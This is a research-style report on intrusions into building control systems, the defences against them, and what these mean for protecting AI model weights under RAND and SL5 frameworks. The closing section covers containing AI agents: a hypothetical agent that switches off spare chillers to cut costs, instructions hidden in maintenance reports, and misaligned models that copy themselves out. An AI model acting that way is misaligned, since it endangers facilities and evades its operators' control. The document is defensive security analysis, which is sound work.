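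## What the incidents share and which safeguards would have stopped them

Intruders have reached building systems, or the companies that look after them, in quite different ways. These eleven cases are among the best documented.

| Case | Way in | Crossed into another network? | Effect | How it came to light | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dallas surgery centre, 2009 | Contract guard at the keyboard | Not reported | No reported change in temperature | The guard's own posts online | Guilty plea |
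| Target, 2013 | Refrigeration contractor's stolen login | Yes, from business systems to cash registers | Theft of about 40 million card numbers | Warning from the Justice Department | Official findings; exact route unknown |
| Google Sydney, 2013 | Unpatched building software on the internet | No; Google said there was no link | None | The researchers told Google | Researchers' demonstration |
| Verkada, 2021 | Support server on the internet | Into cameras at customers' sites; nothing confirmed beyond them | Theft of footage and floor plans | A news outlet's question | Official complaint, untested in court; company's investigation |
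| GDS and STT GDC, 2021 | Flaw in GDS's customer website; disputed at STT GDC | Not reported | Theft of customers' logins | A security company's undercover work | Security company's finding, partly conceded by GDS |
| Johnson Controls, 2023 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Theft of data; ransomware | The company noticed after nearly eight months | Company's statements; theft of floor plans unconfirmed |
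| Lviv heating, 2024 | Vulnerable router | Apparently, from the company's network to heating controllers | Almost two days without heat | Apparently the loss of heat | Security service's confirmation; security company's analysis |
| Ecovacs vacuums, 2024 | Probably a reused password and a weak PIN check | Not reported | Spying on owners and insulting them | The intruders' shouting | Victims' accounts, partly confirmed by the maker |
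| Akira webcam, reported 2025 | Remote access system | Yes, across the victim's network by way of a webcam | Theft and encryption of files | Security software caught only the first attempt | Account by the firm that investigated |
| French supermarkets, 2026 | Remote access to controllers | Not reported | Spoiled food and at least 15 fires; about 700 sites affected | Retailers noticed within hours | Official finding |
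| French blood service, 2026 | Refrigeration supplier's systems | From the supplier to controls at three sites | No loss of plasma | Alarms the same night | Victim's statement; press reports |

### What recurs and what differs

In six of the eleven cases, the risk to a customer came through a company or person it paid: Target's contractor, Verkada, the two data-centre landlords, Johnson Controls, the blood service's supplier and the guard in Dallas. Suppliers attract attackers because one break-in can expose many customers.

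Several intruders also got in through administrators' tools. Google's building software, Verkada's support server and GDS's customer website were all reachable from the internet. Once inside, intruders mostly used functions built for legitimate staff, such as a freezer's defrost cycle.

Unclear ownership is probably another common cause, but there is less evidence for it. Guidance and surveys describe split responsibility as normal in buildings, while accounts of particular incidents seldom establish it. It may be why Google's device in Sydney went unpatched, but Google never confirmed that.

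Victims rarely noticed an intruder on their own. In five cases the news came from law enforcement, a reporter, outside researchers or the intruder's own posts, though GDS may already have known about the flaw in its website. People noticed in Lviv because the heat failed, in the supermarkets because the food warmed, and in the homes with hijacked vacuums because the robot shouted. The blood service was the only case in which the owner's alarms prevented the loss.

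The intruders' aims have less in common. Four cases were thefts, three were sabotage and two involved watching people through cameras. The Dallas guard wanted computers for another purpose, and the researchers in Sydney were giving a demonstration. Only the guard is known to have been on site. Nobody has reported that the saboteurs took data, or that the thieves touched heating, cooling or power.

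None of the eleven intruders is known to have moved from a heating or cooling controller to another network and stolen data there, the scenario people usually mean when they warn about hacked air conditioning. The break-ins through camera-management software that Fadilpašić reported in October 2026 come closest.

### Which cases become public

These cases aren't a fair sample. The Verkada hackers told the press, and the supermarket attack caused fires. Someone reading door logs would have no reason to attract attention, and a company that discovered the intrusion might have no duty to tell anyone. Near misses are also easy to keep private. The near miss at the blood service was presumably reported partly because the supermarkets had been in the news for three weeks.

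Li and colleagues' timeline of attacks on buildings has the same problem. The people behind three of its six cases publicized what they had done: the researchers in Sydney, a hacker who took control of about a hundred rooms at a Shenzhen hotel in 2014, and an engineer who broke into a Singapore hotel's server during a security conference in 2018 and then published the administrator's passwords on a blog.

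Writers also keep returning to the most vivid stories. *Hackers Don't Need Your Passwords They Just Need Your HVAC Contractor* (2026), the title of a trade article, still alludes to the Target breach, although the thieves in that breach did need a password, which they stole from the contractor.

The table therefore can't show how often such break-ins happen or which type is most common. It is better evidence of which defences were missing, though perhaps not of those needed against the most skilled intruders, because victims are least likely to catch them.

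### Inventory and ownership

NIST publishes advice for building owners at two levels of detail. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023) has about 300 pages and covers every type of OT. On 19 August 2026, NIST released a quick-start infographic of immediate steps for owners of building controls who have little money or staff, and said it would publish a draft revision of the guide later in the year. NIST (2026) has also started a multi-year project to work out which protections different types of buildings need. Until that project is finished, owners have to adapt general advice to their own buildings.

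A defender needs to start with an equipment list. Stouffer and colleagues recommend recording each device's location, model and software version, and who owns, operates, maintains and secures it. They also recommend forming one team that includes IT staff, a control engineer, an operator, a network security expert, a manager and someone from physical security.

Such an inventory would probably have helped Google most, since it might have led someone to install the missing fix, but it would not have blocked an attack by itself.

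Most of the cost of keeping a device list is labour. Software that finds devices by querying them can disrupt old controllers, so Stouffer and colleagues advise testing it on offline equipment first. Automatic mapping tools also miss devices that don't use internet protocols, so someone may have to inspect those connections in person. The list goes out of date when a contractor adds a device without telling anyone, and a tenant's list won't normally include the landlord's chillers.

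### Removal from the internet

Taking controls off the open internet is cheap and stops some of the least skilled attackers. It would have kept the researchers out of Google's system and probably protected many of the French shops, although CERT-FR has not identified the flaws the attackers used. The owner mainly loses convenience, because an engineer who used to check a freezer from home now needs a protected connection or has to drive to the shop.

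This measure would not have helped Verkada's customers, whose cameras connected out to the supplier's platform. Stouffer and colleagues warn that owners vary considerably in how they control outgoing traffic, and suggest restricting it as strictly as incoming traffic. That could stop a hijacked camera from contacting an unknown server. But a cloud camera has to contact its supplier, and the Verkada hackers sent their commands through the supplier.

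### Supplier access

Stouffer and colleagues recommend that remote access to OT last only as long as the job and require a second proof of identity, which would also have helped Target. They recommend that the owner's staff start the connection from inside the OT network, tell the operators about it, monitor what the supplier does and close it afterwards, ideally with an automatic timer. They also suggest labelling the equipment that carries the connection so that staff can quickly disconnect an intruder.

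Giving the supplier only temporary access might have protected the blood service, but perhaps the supplier needed a permanent connection to monitor the cold rooms. Some customers also pay for constant access. Stouffer and colleagues mention support contracts that promise a response within 15 minutes at any hour, and an owner might have to renegotiate such a contract before disconnecting the supplier's modem.

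The effort is worthwhile partly because states deliberately attack suppliers, whereas Target's thieves may have found their contractor by luck. WBDG, a reference site for building designers, quotes a US government alert about Russian government hackers who first broke into suppliers with weaker security, which the alert calls "staging targets", and used those suppliers' networks to reach their intended victims. In several cases, the hackers got into corporate computers that held data from power plant control systems.

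Restricting remote access doesn't help when the supplier runs the whole system, as Verkada did, and it does little about a contractor already in the building, like the guard in Dallas. The guide's advice to let only approved programs run is more relevant to the guard's case, and it suits building controls because their software rarely changes. This restriction would have blocked his remote-access program unless he could also edit the list of approved programs.

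### Segmentation and one-way gateways

Segmentation would probably have kept Target's intruders away from the cash registers and stopped the Akira group from using a webcam to reach its victim's files. It might also have protected the heating controllers in Lviv. It would have helped less in the supermarkets if the attackers could reach the refrigeration controllers directly.

Stouffer and colleagues recommend that firewalls block all traffic except what the owner has specifically allowed. The hard part is knowing which traffic the equipment needs. If nobody knows, they suggest temporarily allowing and recording all traffic between two parts of the network, then writing the rules from the recording. Someone has to review the recording critically, because it will also include traffic from any intruder already inside the network.

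Owners can save money by dividing one network switch into groups of ports that communicate only within their own group, but the guide advises separate switches for the most critical equipment. Neither arrangement stops an intruder from moving between devices in the same group, and some attacks on building protocols can pass through a firewall that allows those protocols.

Zero trust, which Cloudflare credited with protecting its offices, checks each request separately to limit an attacker's movement within a group. CISA (2026) and four other US agencies published a guide in April on applying it to OT. Stouffer and colleagues caution that many controllers can't support the necessary technology, and suggest applying zero trust to the servers and workstations at the levels above them.

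A one-way gateway gives the controls stronger protection, because an intruder on the office network can't send commands to a chiller through it, whatever passwords they have. It would probably have stopped the attack in Lviv if all traffic to the controllers had to pass through it. However, the supplier has to send a technician for every adjustment or repair. The gateway also doesn't protect against a second connection that bypasses it, and according to the guide, a maintenance laptop with its own radio may connect to two networks at once.

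A one-way gateway that sends data from the chillers to the office network protects the chillers from an intruder in the office network. It protects the office network less, because an intruder in the building controls could still send data through it. That intruder would receive no replies, however, which would make the office network much harder to explore.

### Authenticated protocols

BACnet Secure Connect is a version of BACnet that checks who is sending a message. *Learn How BACnet Secure Connect Is Changing System Integration* (2025) explains that every device needs a certificate, a digital proof of identity, to join the network. The devices encrypt their messages and usually send them through a central hub, with a second hub as a backup. A stranger who plugs a laptop into the building's network therefore can't send commands to a controller.

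Of the eleven cases, this type of protection might have stopped only the one in Lviv, where the malware sent commands that the controllers could not check. Those controllers used Modbus, which has a secure version of its own. Certificates would not have stopped the researchers in Sydney, who had the administrator's password, or the Verkada hackers, who had the support staff's credentials, because their commands would have come from a legitimate server.

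Secure Connect still seems to be uncommon. Manzella and Hastings, whose study of attack detection is described below, write that owners rarely use it, but they cite a 2015 paper that predates Secure Connect. Siemens' *Desigo System BACnet Secure connect* (2025) is better evidence. It describes a "huge installed base" of insecure equipment that owners will need to upgrade in steps. Secure devices can communicate with older ones during the upgrade, but messages to the older devices lack the new protection on the last part of the route.

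CISA interviewed operators in water, transport, chemicals, energy and food about why they seldom use secure protocols. Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* summarizes its findings, published in February 2026. Upgrading a component could cost as much as buying it had, and some makers charged an extra licence fee. Because operators managed the devices and security teams managed the certificates, neither group was fully responsible for renewing the certificates. Operators also feared that an expired certificate would make equipment reject a critical safety message.

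CISA's interviews did not include the commercial buildings sector, but the article on Secure Connect also names installing certificates as the most common problem. Government buying advice published by IC3, the FBI's internet crime centre, suggests choosing products that "fail loudly" when a certificate expires but let critical processes continue.

Many operators also assumed that secure communication meant encrypting everything, but CISA recommends signing OT messages broadly and encrypting only sensitive data, such as passwords. Encryption hides a message, while signing proves who sent it and that nobody has changed it. Signing matters more for a chiller, because a false command is much more dangerous than a leaked water temperature reading.

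### Monitoring

Better monitoring could have shortened the four months of access in Dallas, the nearly eight at Johnson Controls and the nine in Lviv. Building equipment should be easier to monitor than office computers because its traffic is more repetitive. Stouffer and colleagues recommend only listening at first, to learn what traffic is normal. They are cautious about blocking suspicious traffic automatically because a mistake could interrupt the equipment. Encryption can prevent monitoring tools from inspecting messages, so Secure Connect may make monitoring harder.

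In *Enhancing Attack Detection Capabilities in BACnet/IP Networks Using Machine-Learning Models*, Manzella and Hastings (2026) tested whether software could recognize attacks on BACnet. They simulated a small commercial building with a central controller, an air handling unit, a chiller and two units that regulate the air in separate zones. Temperatures changed gradually in response to the equipment, and the traffic varied with the time of day. A sixth machine carried out six types of attack. Five detection models learned from normal traffic only, then had to identify the attacker's packets (the small units in which networks send data). The researchers hid network addresses from the models to keep them from simply learning to flag the attacker's machine.

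The best model on average was a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around normal traffic and flags anything outside it. In the table, recall is the share of attack packets the model caught, and precision is the share of flagged packets that were attacks. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so a perfect detector scores 1.

| Attack | Recall | Precision | F1 |
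| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flood of requests to read data | Over 99% | 99% | 0.99 |
| Flood of messages searching for devices | Over 99% | 98% | 0.99 |
| Listing the devices and their data | 99% | 93% | 0.96 |
| Changing critical settings | 93% | 68% | 0.79 |
| Sudden false sensor value | 95% | 65% | 0.77 |
| Replay of old sensor values | 87% | 56% | 0.68 |

The average F1 was 0.86. The score for listing devices is above 0.99 in the abstract but 0.96 in the detailed results. Another model, isolation forest, scored higher on detecting changed settings, at 0.88, but missed nearly all the floods, so a defender might want to run more than one model.

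The model was worst at detecting the attacks that most resemble real sabotage. The French attackers changed settings and the malware in Lviv altered temperature readings, which takes far fewer messages than a flood. False alarms would also be a bigger problem in a real building. The setting that the researchers chose allows the model to treat up to about 1% of its normal training traffic as suspicious. At that rate, a network carrying 100,000 normal packets a day would produce

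100,000 × 0.01 = 1,000 false alarms a day.

Target's staff misjudged real warnings among a few hundred.

The study's main limitation, as Manzella and Hastings acknowledge, is that it used a simulation, and real networks are larger and less regular. They also used the sudden false reading to choose the models' settings, which a defender facing an unknown attack could not do. But network addresses would help a real defender, at least until an intruder took over a legitimate machine. A separate thermometer may still be the simplest way to detect changed temperatures.

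### Manual fallback

If the other safeguards fail, staff may still be able to run the equipment by hand. Stouffer and colleagues recommend designing systems to shift gradually from normal operation to an emergency mode in which operators do more, and then to fully manual control. They also point to mechanical parts, such as manual valves and pressure relief valves, that can limit damage whatever the software does.

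Manual control was enough in the German office building attacked in 2021, and it might have saved some of the supermarkets' food. The main cost is staffing, because people who have practised on the actual equipment need to be nearby day and night.

Strong login rules can delay an operator who has to enter a password in an emergency. Where that delay is too risky, the guide suggests other protection, such as a badge-controlled door to the control room. The security of the controls then depends partly on the door system, which is also on a facility network.

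Manual fallback helps only against sabotage. A thief or spy usually leaves the equipment running normally, so staff would have no reason to switch to manual control.

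## What this means for protecting model weights

A compromised facility network could help someone steal a lab's model weights, even though chillers, cameras and door controllers don't store them. It could provide a path to other machines, make it easier to get into the building, or reveal who works there and on what. How much this helps depends on who the thief is and whether an easier route exists.

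### How RAND scores the routes to the weights

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* sorts 38 attack vectors, or ways of stealing weights, into nine categories. Building controls don't have their own category. Air conditioning appears under supply chain attacks, and hacked cameras and digital locks appear under physical access.

RAND scored each vector for five classes of attacker, which match its five security levels. The weakest class is roughly one person with some professional skill, several days and up to $1,000. The strongest is roughly 1,000 specialists with years to work, up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure. A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20%, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80%. An attack counts as successful if it directly brings the attacker closer to the weights.

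The first six vectors below are those a compromised building could most plausibly assist. The last four are ordinary routes for comparison.

| Attack vector | Amateurs | Professionals | Crime syndicates, insiders | Most state operations | Top-priority state operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Services and equipment the lab uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Suppliers that can see the lab's data | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
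| Evading physical access control systems | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Direct physical access to sensitive machines | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Digital access to air-gapped networks | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Social engineering, such as phishing | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Exposed passwords and keys | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Known software flaws the owner hasn't patched | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
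| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

The scores assume that the victim is an average technology company with only basic security (SL1), so a careful lab should be harder to attack than they suggest. On the other hand, they describe a single operation. If an attack has a 10% chance of success and ten groups try it independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

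The scores are a rough average of expert opinion, and most of the experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors. According to RAND, the experts disagreed more about physical access, supply chains and human intelligence than about ordinary hacking, and more about states than about criminals. The scores most relevant to buildings are therefore among the least certain.

### A path to other machines

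The scores in the row for services and equipment, 4 for crime syndicates and 5 for states, are weak evidence that hacked air conditioning is a serious threat. This vector covers almost everything a lab buys, including processors, printers, operating systems, chat software and the wiring in the walls. Many of RAND's examples involve widely used software or hardware. In the SolarWinds attack, for instance, the intruders compromised one software supplier and through it affected Microsoft, Intel and parts of the US government.

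RAND's main building example is the Target breach. When discussing stolen credentials, RAND correctly writes that the attackers used a refrigeration contractor's access to Target's network. But when discussing supply chains, it writes that they "used the chain's HVAC system to penetrate the network", which the better evidence does not support. It also repeats the inflated total of 110 million customers.

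RAND adds that national security experts consider low-tech infrastructure generally "rife" with such vulnerabilities. Their judgment fits what is known about unauthenticated protocols and missing updates. But a flawed controller is useful to a thief only if it has some connection to the machines that hold the weights. If it does, the rest of the theft may be fairly easy, since RAND gives crime syndicates and states a score of 5 for expanding their access once they have a foothold.

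A lab that met RAND's SL3 would put more barriers in an intruder's way than Target did. It would keep its weights on dedicated devices, and even authorized staff would work with the weights only through software designed to make copying difficult. An intruder who came in through a chiller would have to get past the same barriers as one who came in through a phishing email, though fewer people would be watching the chiller.

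### Help with getting into the building

RAND's scores for evading physical access control systems rise from 1 for syndicates and insiders to 3 for most state operations and 5 for the highest-priority ones, the steepest rise of any row in the table. The scores depend partly on whether an attacker would be willing to take the risk, and walking into a guarded building is much riskier than sending an email. This is why some scores are low even though a single engineer found a way to open Google's doors. Insiders have little need of the method because they already have badges.

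The score of 5 is based mostly on expert judgement. RAND's examples are three demonstrations or attacks on hotel locks, and the Verkada breach. RAND acknowledges that the Verkada hackers did not use the cameras to break in anywhere.

Physical entry is useful to a thief because encryption doesn't fully protect a machine the thief can touch. The thief may be able to leave something behind that captures a password the next time an employee logs in. However, the intruders in RAND's examples didn't hack any doors. At the London office of the Japanese bank Sumitomo Mitsui, thieves posed as overnight cleaners and put password-recording devices on computers in an attempt to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. At a Chicago data centre, robbers overcame the guard and took thousands of dollars' worth of servers in the fourth break-in there in two years.

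RAND points out that a cleaner or repairer can pose a risk without working on the sensitive machine, as long as the job includes access to the room it is in. This applies to the people who service cooling units and fire alarms. A lab that put all its effort into securing its door controllers could still lose its weights to someone the staff let in to change a filter.

### Information about people and research

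Door logs and camera footage can help a thief choose an employee to bribe, threaten or deceive. RAND gives bribery and extortion each a 4 for crime syndicates and most state operations, and a 5 for top-priority state operations, so this information would help with methods that already work well. The logs and footage may not be decisive, because professional networking sites also show who works at a lab, but those sites don't show when employees leave the building at night.

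Facility information can also leak without hacking. In 2017, a Heathrow Airport employee dropped an unencrypted USB stick in a London street. It contained security patrol routes, camera locations and plans for protecting the Queen.

Attackers can steal research ideas directly through a building's cameras and microphones because a method, unlike model weights, can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extends RAND's framework from weights to the methods labs use to build and improve models. The study drew on consultations with 20 experts and identified 44 attack vectors. Participants in its workshop thought even an idea as important as the attention mechanism, which is central to modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call.

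Such ideas are valuable because they reduce the computing a lab needs. The computing required to reach a given level of performance in language models fell by half about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Over a year, that is a factor of

2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8.

A thief who learns a training method can use it in every later model if they have the chips and engineers, whereas copying weights gets them only one model. A lab that wants to protect both therefore has more reason to keep cameras away from whiteboards than a lab concerned only with weights.

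### Where facility systems rank

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* argues that protecting physical and OT attack surfaces matters more when the attacker is a sophisticated state. It adds that, outside classified environments, current data-centre standards rarely recommend enough protection against signals leaking from equipment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research indicating that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers, and lists facility security among the investments needed to close the gaps.

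The case for ranking other weaknesses higher is also strong. Phishing, exposed passwords and unpatched software score at least as high as any building-related vector for every class of attacker. RAND's experts disagreed about a great deal, but generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk and that labs should put significant effort into reducing it. Participants in the later study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated threats from human intelligence and from staff and process weaknesses as highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs upwards. That study was about ideas, which employees can give away by accident, so the result applies less directly to weights.

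The known model leaks also had more to do with people than with building systems. RAND counts at least one permanent leak of a leading model, and perhaps two. It cites reports on models from Meta and Mistral, both of which seem to have leaked through people who had legitimately received the files.

Specifying the attacker resolves much of this disagreement. Against a crime syndicate, a lab should worry far more about passwords and employees than about forged badges. Against a top-priority state operation, nearly every row of the table is a 4 or a 5, so the ranking gives little guidance, and the attacker could use any route the lab neglects. RAND warns that spending more on one category does not make up for a gap in another.

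The building is also worth thinking about early, even if it ranks low, because it is slow to change. A lab can require security keys for every login within weeks, but it can't quickly move a wall, install a separate chiller plant or replace a landlord. The *International AI Safety Report* says that securing facilities and hardware supply chains would likely take years.

### What the SL5 draft asks of a building

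In *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (March 2026), Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues set out what such a building might require. They work with the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, though according to the acknowledgements this does not imply endorsement. The document is a preliminary draft, version 0.1, and covers only measures that labs have to begin years ahead. Many of its physical security rules come from those for the rooms where US intelligence agencies handle their most sensitive secrets.

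The draft puts model development, training and internal use on an air-gapped network, which can include several sites joined by encrypted links. Within it, "weight enclaves" contain the machines that need direct access to the weights, for example to train or run a model. Each enclave must be in a single building and may run only code that staff have tested and cryptographically signed. Enclaves can't connect directly to one another. To move more data out of an enclave than its outbound limit allows, staff must carry it on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

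All of this equipment must be in protected rooms called Red Zones, and several rules for these rooms would affect the facility systems described in earlier sections.

| Rule for a Red Zone | Consequence for the building |
| --- | --- |
| No cameras, microphones or wireless devices | No cloud cameras like Verkada's, and no patrol robots with a camera and a radio |
| A cleared employee escorts every vendor continuously and logs what they do | No cooling engineer works alone |
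| Two authorized people are present at all times | A lone insider, like the guard in Dallas, would need an accomplice or an inattentive colleague |
| Double doors that interlock, with sensors and more than one proof of identity | A forged badge would not be enough by itself |
| Walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier, including where ducts, power and fire suppression pass through | Nobody can use a utility opening to get in or listen |
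| Shielding against radio signals, and power conditioning | Outsiders can't learn about the computing from radio emissions or the power line |

These rules would close many of the routes that a compromised facility network could give an attacker. They would also slow maintenance and take up staff time. If a fan fails inside a Red Zone, the technician can't start until someone with the highest of the draft's five clearances is free to escort them, and the escort can't do other work during the repair.

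Server room security matters so much partly because AI chips can't yet protect themselves from physical attacks. Thiergart and colleagues want chips that resist tampering and decrypt weights only inside the chip, but the makers of current commercial chips don't intend their protections to stop physical attacks. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, argues that hardware that kept custody of the weights would leave much less for an attacker to target. If such hardware becomes available and works, a stranger in the server room will threaten the weights less than today, though they could still unplug the servers.

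### Power, cooling and fire suppression

The draft is incomplete where facility networks are most relevant. An appendix lists as an open question how to isolate power, cooling and fire suppression that several Red Zones share. The draft also leaves open whether a weight enclave needs its own rack, room or building.

Even after a builder seals the gap around a chilled-water pipe, water still has to flow through it and something has to control the pump. If the pump's controller is outside the Red Zone on an ordinary building network, an intruder on that network can't read the weights but may be able to stop the servers. RAND's levels don't cover sabotage, but the draft is meant to, because Thiergart and colleagues aim to protect the availability and integrity of models as well as their secrecy.

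Temperature monitoring also sends data out of an enclave, because operators outside will want to know how hot the servers are. Data would leave even through a one-way gateway. The limit on outbound data would have to cover this channel, or the readings would have to stay inside and someone in the room would have to watch them.

A lab that rents space in a data centre may also have to share a chiller plant with other tenants, and it can't isolate its portion of the water. It could ask for a dedicated plant, but a landlord is much more likely to agree before construction than afterwards.

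### What a limit on outbound data achieves

The draft's last defence against theft is a physical cap on how fast data can leave an enclave. The cap should work even if an intruder has got past every other defence unnoticed, because a model is much larger than the answers it produces.

Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes. Its size is

10¹² × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes = 1.6 × 10¹³ bits.

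At 1 gigabit per second, a fast office connection, copying it takes

1.6 × 10¹³ ÷ 10⁹ = 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

At 1 megabit per second, it takes a thousand times as long, about 185 days. The table compares this with a 256-bit cryptographic key.

| Outbound limit | Whole model | 256-bit key |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | Under a millionth of a second |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | About a quarter of a millisecond |
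| 1 kilobit per second | About 507 years | About a quarter of a second |

A limit of 1 megabit per second would stretch a theft that could be finished overnight to half a year. But judging by past building intrusions, half a year may not be enough. The intruders at Johnson Controls had access for about 235 days before the company noticed. In that time, a thief limited to 1 megabit per second could have copied the whole two terabytes with seven weeks to spare. The thief would have had to use the entire connection throughout the copying, which would have crowded out the lab's own work and should have been obvious. With half the connection, the theft would have taken just over a year.

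The result also depends on the file's size. Labs often store weights at lower precision to make models cheaper to run, and a copy with half a byte per parameter would take only 46 days. Thiergart and colleagues list the right limit as an open question, because it depends on the model's size and on how long a lab thinks it might take to notice a theft.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about such bandwidth limits. Some thought them incredibly useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to it. The experts may have been picturing different kinds of use. A connection of 1 megabit per second can carry about 20,000 English words per second, which is more than a research team could read but far too little for a service with millions of customers. The SL5 draft is mainly for a lab that uses its best models internally to automate research, and a strict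 limit is much more plausible for such a lab. The draft suggests that the lab save capacity by removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave.

None of this protects small secrets such as encryption keys. A limit strict enough to delay the theft of a model for five centuries would delay the theft of a key by a quarter of a second. For the same reason, signals that leak from equipment, such as changes in its power use or the sounds it makes, are more dangerous to keys than to weights. According to RAND, many experts think it infeasible to extract a whole model through such signals, but researchers have used $3,000 of equipment to recover cryptographic keys from outside a room. The draft therefore calls for storing keys on the AI chip, in dedicated hardware that the rest of the computer can't read. A stolen key is useful only with an encrypted copy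 of the weights, so the lab also has to account for every backup and every drive that staff carry between enclaves.

The cap also works only if data has no other way out. If any machine in the enclave were connected to the building's network as well, and that network had its own internet line, data could leave through that line and bypass the cap.

### Stuxnet and the limits of an air gap

An air gap can fail, as Stuxnet showed. This malware sabotaged centrifuges at Natanz, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant whose control systems had no internet connection. According to a Yahoo News report that RAND cites, a mechanic allegedly carried the malware in on a USB device and plugged the device into either the control systems or an engineer's computer. The operation reportedly set up several front companies just to get the mechanic into the plant, and compromised five vendors beforehand. Stuxnet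 also exploited at least four software flaws that the makers didn't yet know about.

The account of the mechanic is a press report about a secret operation, so its details are less certain than the fact that the malware got in. If the account is right, the planners used maintenance access to cross the air gap, which makes the SL5 draft's escort rule look less excessive. However, Stuxnet was a small program carried into a facility, and its success doesn't show that anyone could carry terabytes out.

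The security company ESET identified 17 sets of malware over 15 years that, like Stuxnet, used USB devices to reach air-gapped networks, and it suspected state involvement in all of them. Air gaps can also fail by accident. One expert told RAND that automated tests of classified US networks had detected unintended communication with the outside about 300 times a year. RAND still gives most state operations a score of only 2 for crossing an air gap, compared with 5 for phishing, but it gives top-priority operations a 4 for crossing one. An air gap would therefore stop many attackers, though a lab at SL5 can't rely on it alone.

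RAND also warns that an attacker might deliberately disrupt an important service so that staff hurrying to restore it would connect something to the isolated network. A cooling or power failure would put staff under this pressure, whether or not an attacker caused it. RAND's SL5 measures therefore put security ahead of availability, and forbid staff to connect an outside device even to diagnose a critical fault. A lab would have to decide this in advance, because few engineers would want to argue for the rule while servers were overheating.

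### What NIST and the labs have published

The US government is drafting its own guidance, but it does not yet cover building systems. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft published on 27 July, examines threats to the computers, storage and networks that run AI. It excludes the building, the site's perimeter, the people and supply chain involved in operations, and the OT that manages power and cooling. Guo and Tomlinson write that a separate effort will cover the OT, but they give no date. NIST accepted comments on the draft until 25 September 2026.

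Guo and Tomlinson mention attacks on power and cooling once, as a way to deny service, but don't connect them with model theft, which they discuss elsewhere as a major threat. This matches the incident record, in which saboteurs, but not thieves, tampered with temperatures. The omission could leave a gap if the companion effort takes the same view, because door systems, cameras and contractors' accounts matter more for theft than for keeping the servers running. The draft agrees with RAND and the SL5 Task Force on limiting the rate at which data enters and leaves, which it notes some high-security data centres can do.

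According to the *International AI Safety Report*, some developers have committed to protecting their weights against crime syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to RAND's SL3, while others have made no public security commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer that promises measures based on RAND's recommendations, but only "if and when" it finds that its models have reached certain dangerous capabilities. Those measures would make theft "extremely difficult for non-state actors, and eventually state-level actors". The evaluation gave this developer 0% for measurable security thresholds because it had set none.

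The promise to act once a model becomes dangerous is reasonable for passwords and access rights, which a lab can change quickly, but it works badly for buildings. If a lab finds that a new model needs SL5 protection but the model is on servers in a shared hall with the landlord's cooling and cameras, the lab would have to move the model or accept weaker protection for years. The SL5 Task Force wants labs to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, which is possible only if they have already built or reserved the right rooms.

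## What this means for containing an AI agent inside the facility

Sealed rooms and an air gap keep intruders away from a model, but they do little to restrain a model that already works inside. A lab that uses agents for research runs them on the protected machines, often with the credentials they need. It might also ask an agent to manage the building's cooling or respond to building alarms. There appears to be no public account of an agent misusing a lab's building controls, so the evidence comes from AI that already runs cooling systems, tests of models' hacking ability, and incidents in 2026 in which agents did things online that their operators had not intended.

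### How an agent differs from an intruder

An AI agent would start at the lab's computers and move towards the building's network, the reverse of the route taken by an outsider who uses the building to reach the lab's models. This affects segmentation, because a firewall that stops a hacked chiller from contacting a server may still let a server send commands to the chiller so that operators can change the temperature from their desks.

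Like an AI agent, the guard in Dallas started inside the defences, but he had to get into a locked room, where someone could have seen him. An agent can send commands from its server at any hour, and a lab may run many copies of it at once.

An agent can do harm without bad intentions. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) starts from a US government definition in which insiders use their authorized access "wittingly or unwittingly" to cause damage. Suppose a lab tells an agent to reduce the electricity bill, and the agent switches off the spare chillers. The harm appears only when one of the remaining chillers breaks down on a hot day. Every command came from an authorized account, so there would have been nothing to trigger a monitoring tool that looks for intruders.

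An outsider could also hide instructions in something the agent reads, such as a maintenance report. Thiergart and colleagues want labs to screen all incoming data for content designed to compromise AI models or data-centre operations, but concede that the best available defences are not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

Thiergart and colleagues' SL5 draft also covers misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. It calls models that might sabotage research or copy themselves out of the lab "a distinct form of insider threat", but contains no measures specific to them. Thiergart and colleagues argue that defences against states overlap substantially with those needed against such models, and they expect later versions to address the threat more directly.

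The network measures would probably also help contain an AI agent. The cap on outbound data would slow a model copying itself as much as it would slow a thief. The draft also bars experiments run by AI models from the enclaves that hold model weights. Those experiments run on confined machines with limited privileges, because a lab that automates its research will want to run code that no person has fully reviewed.

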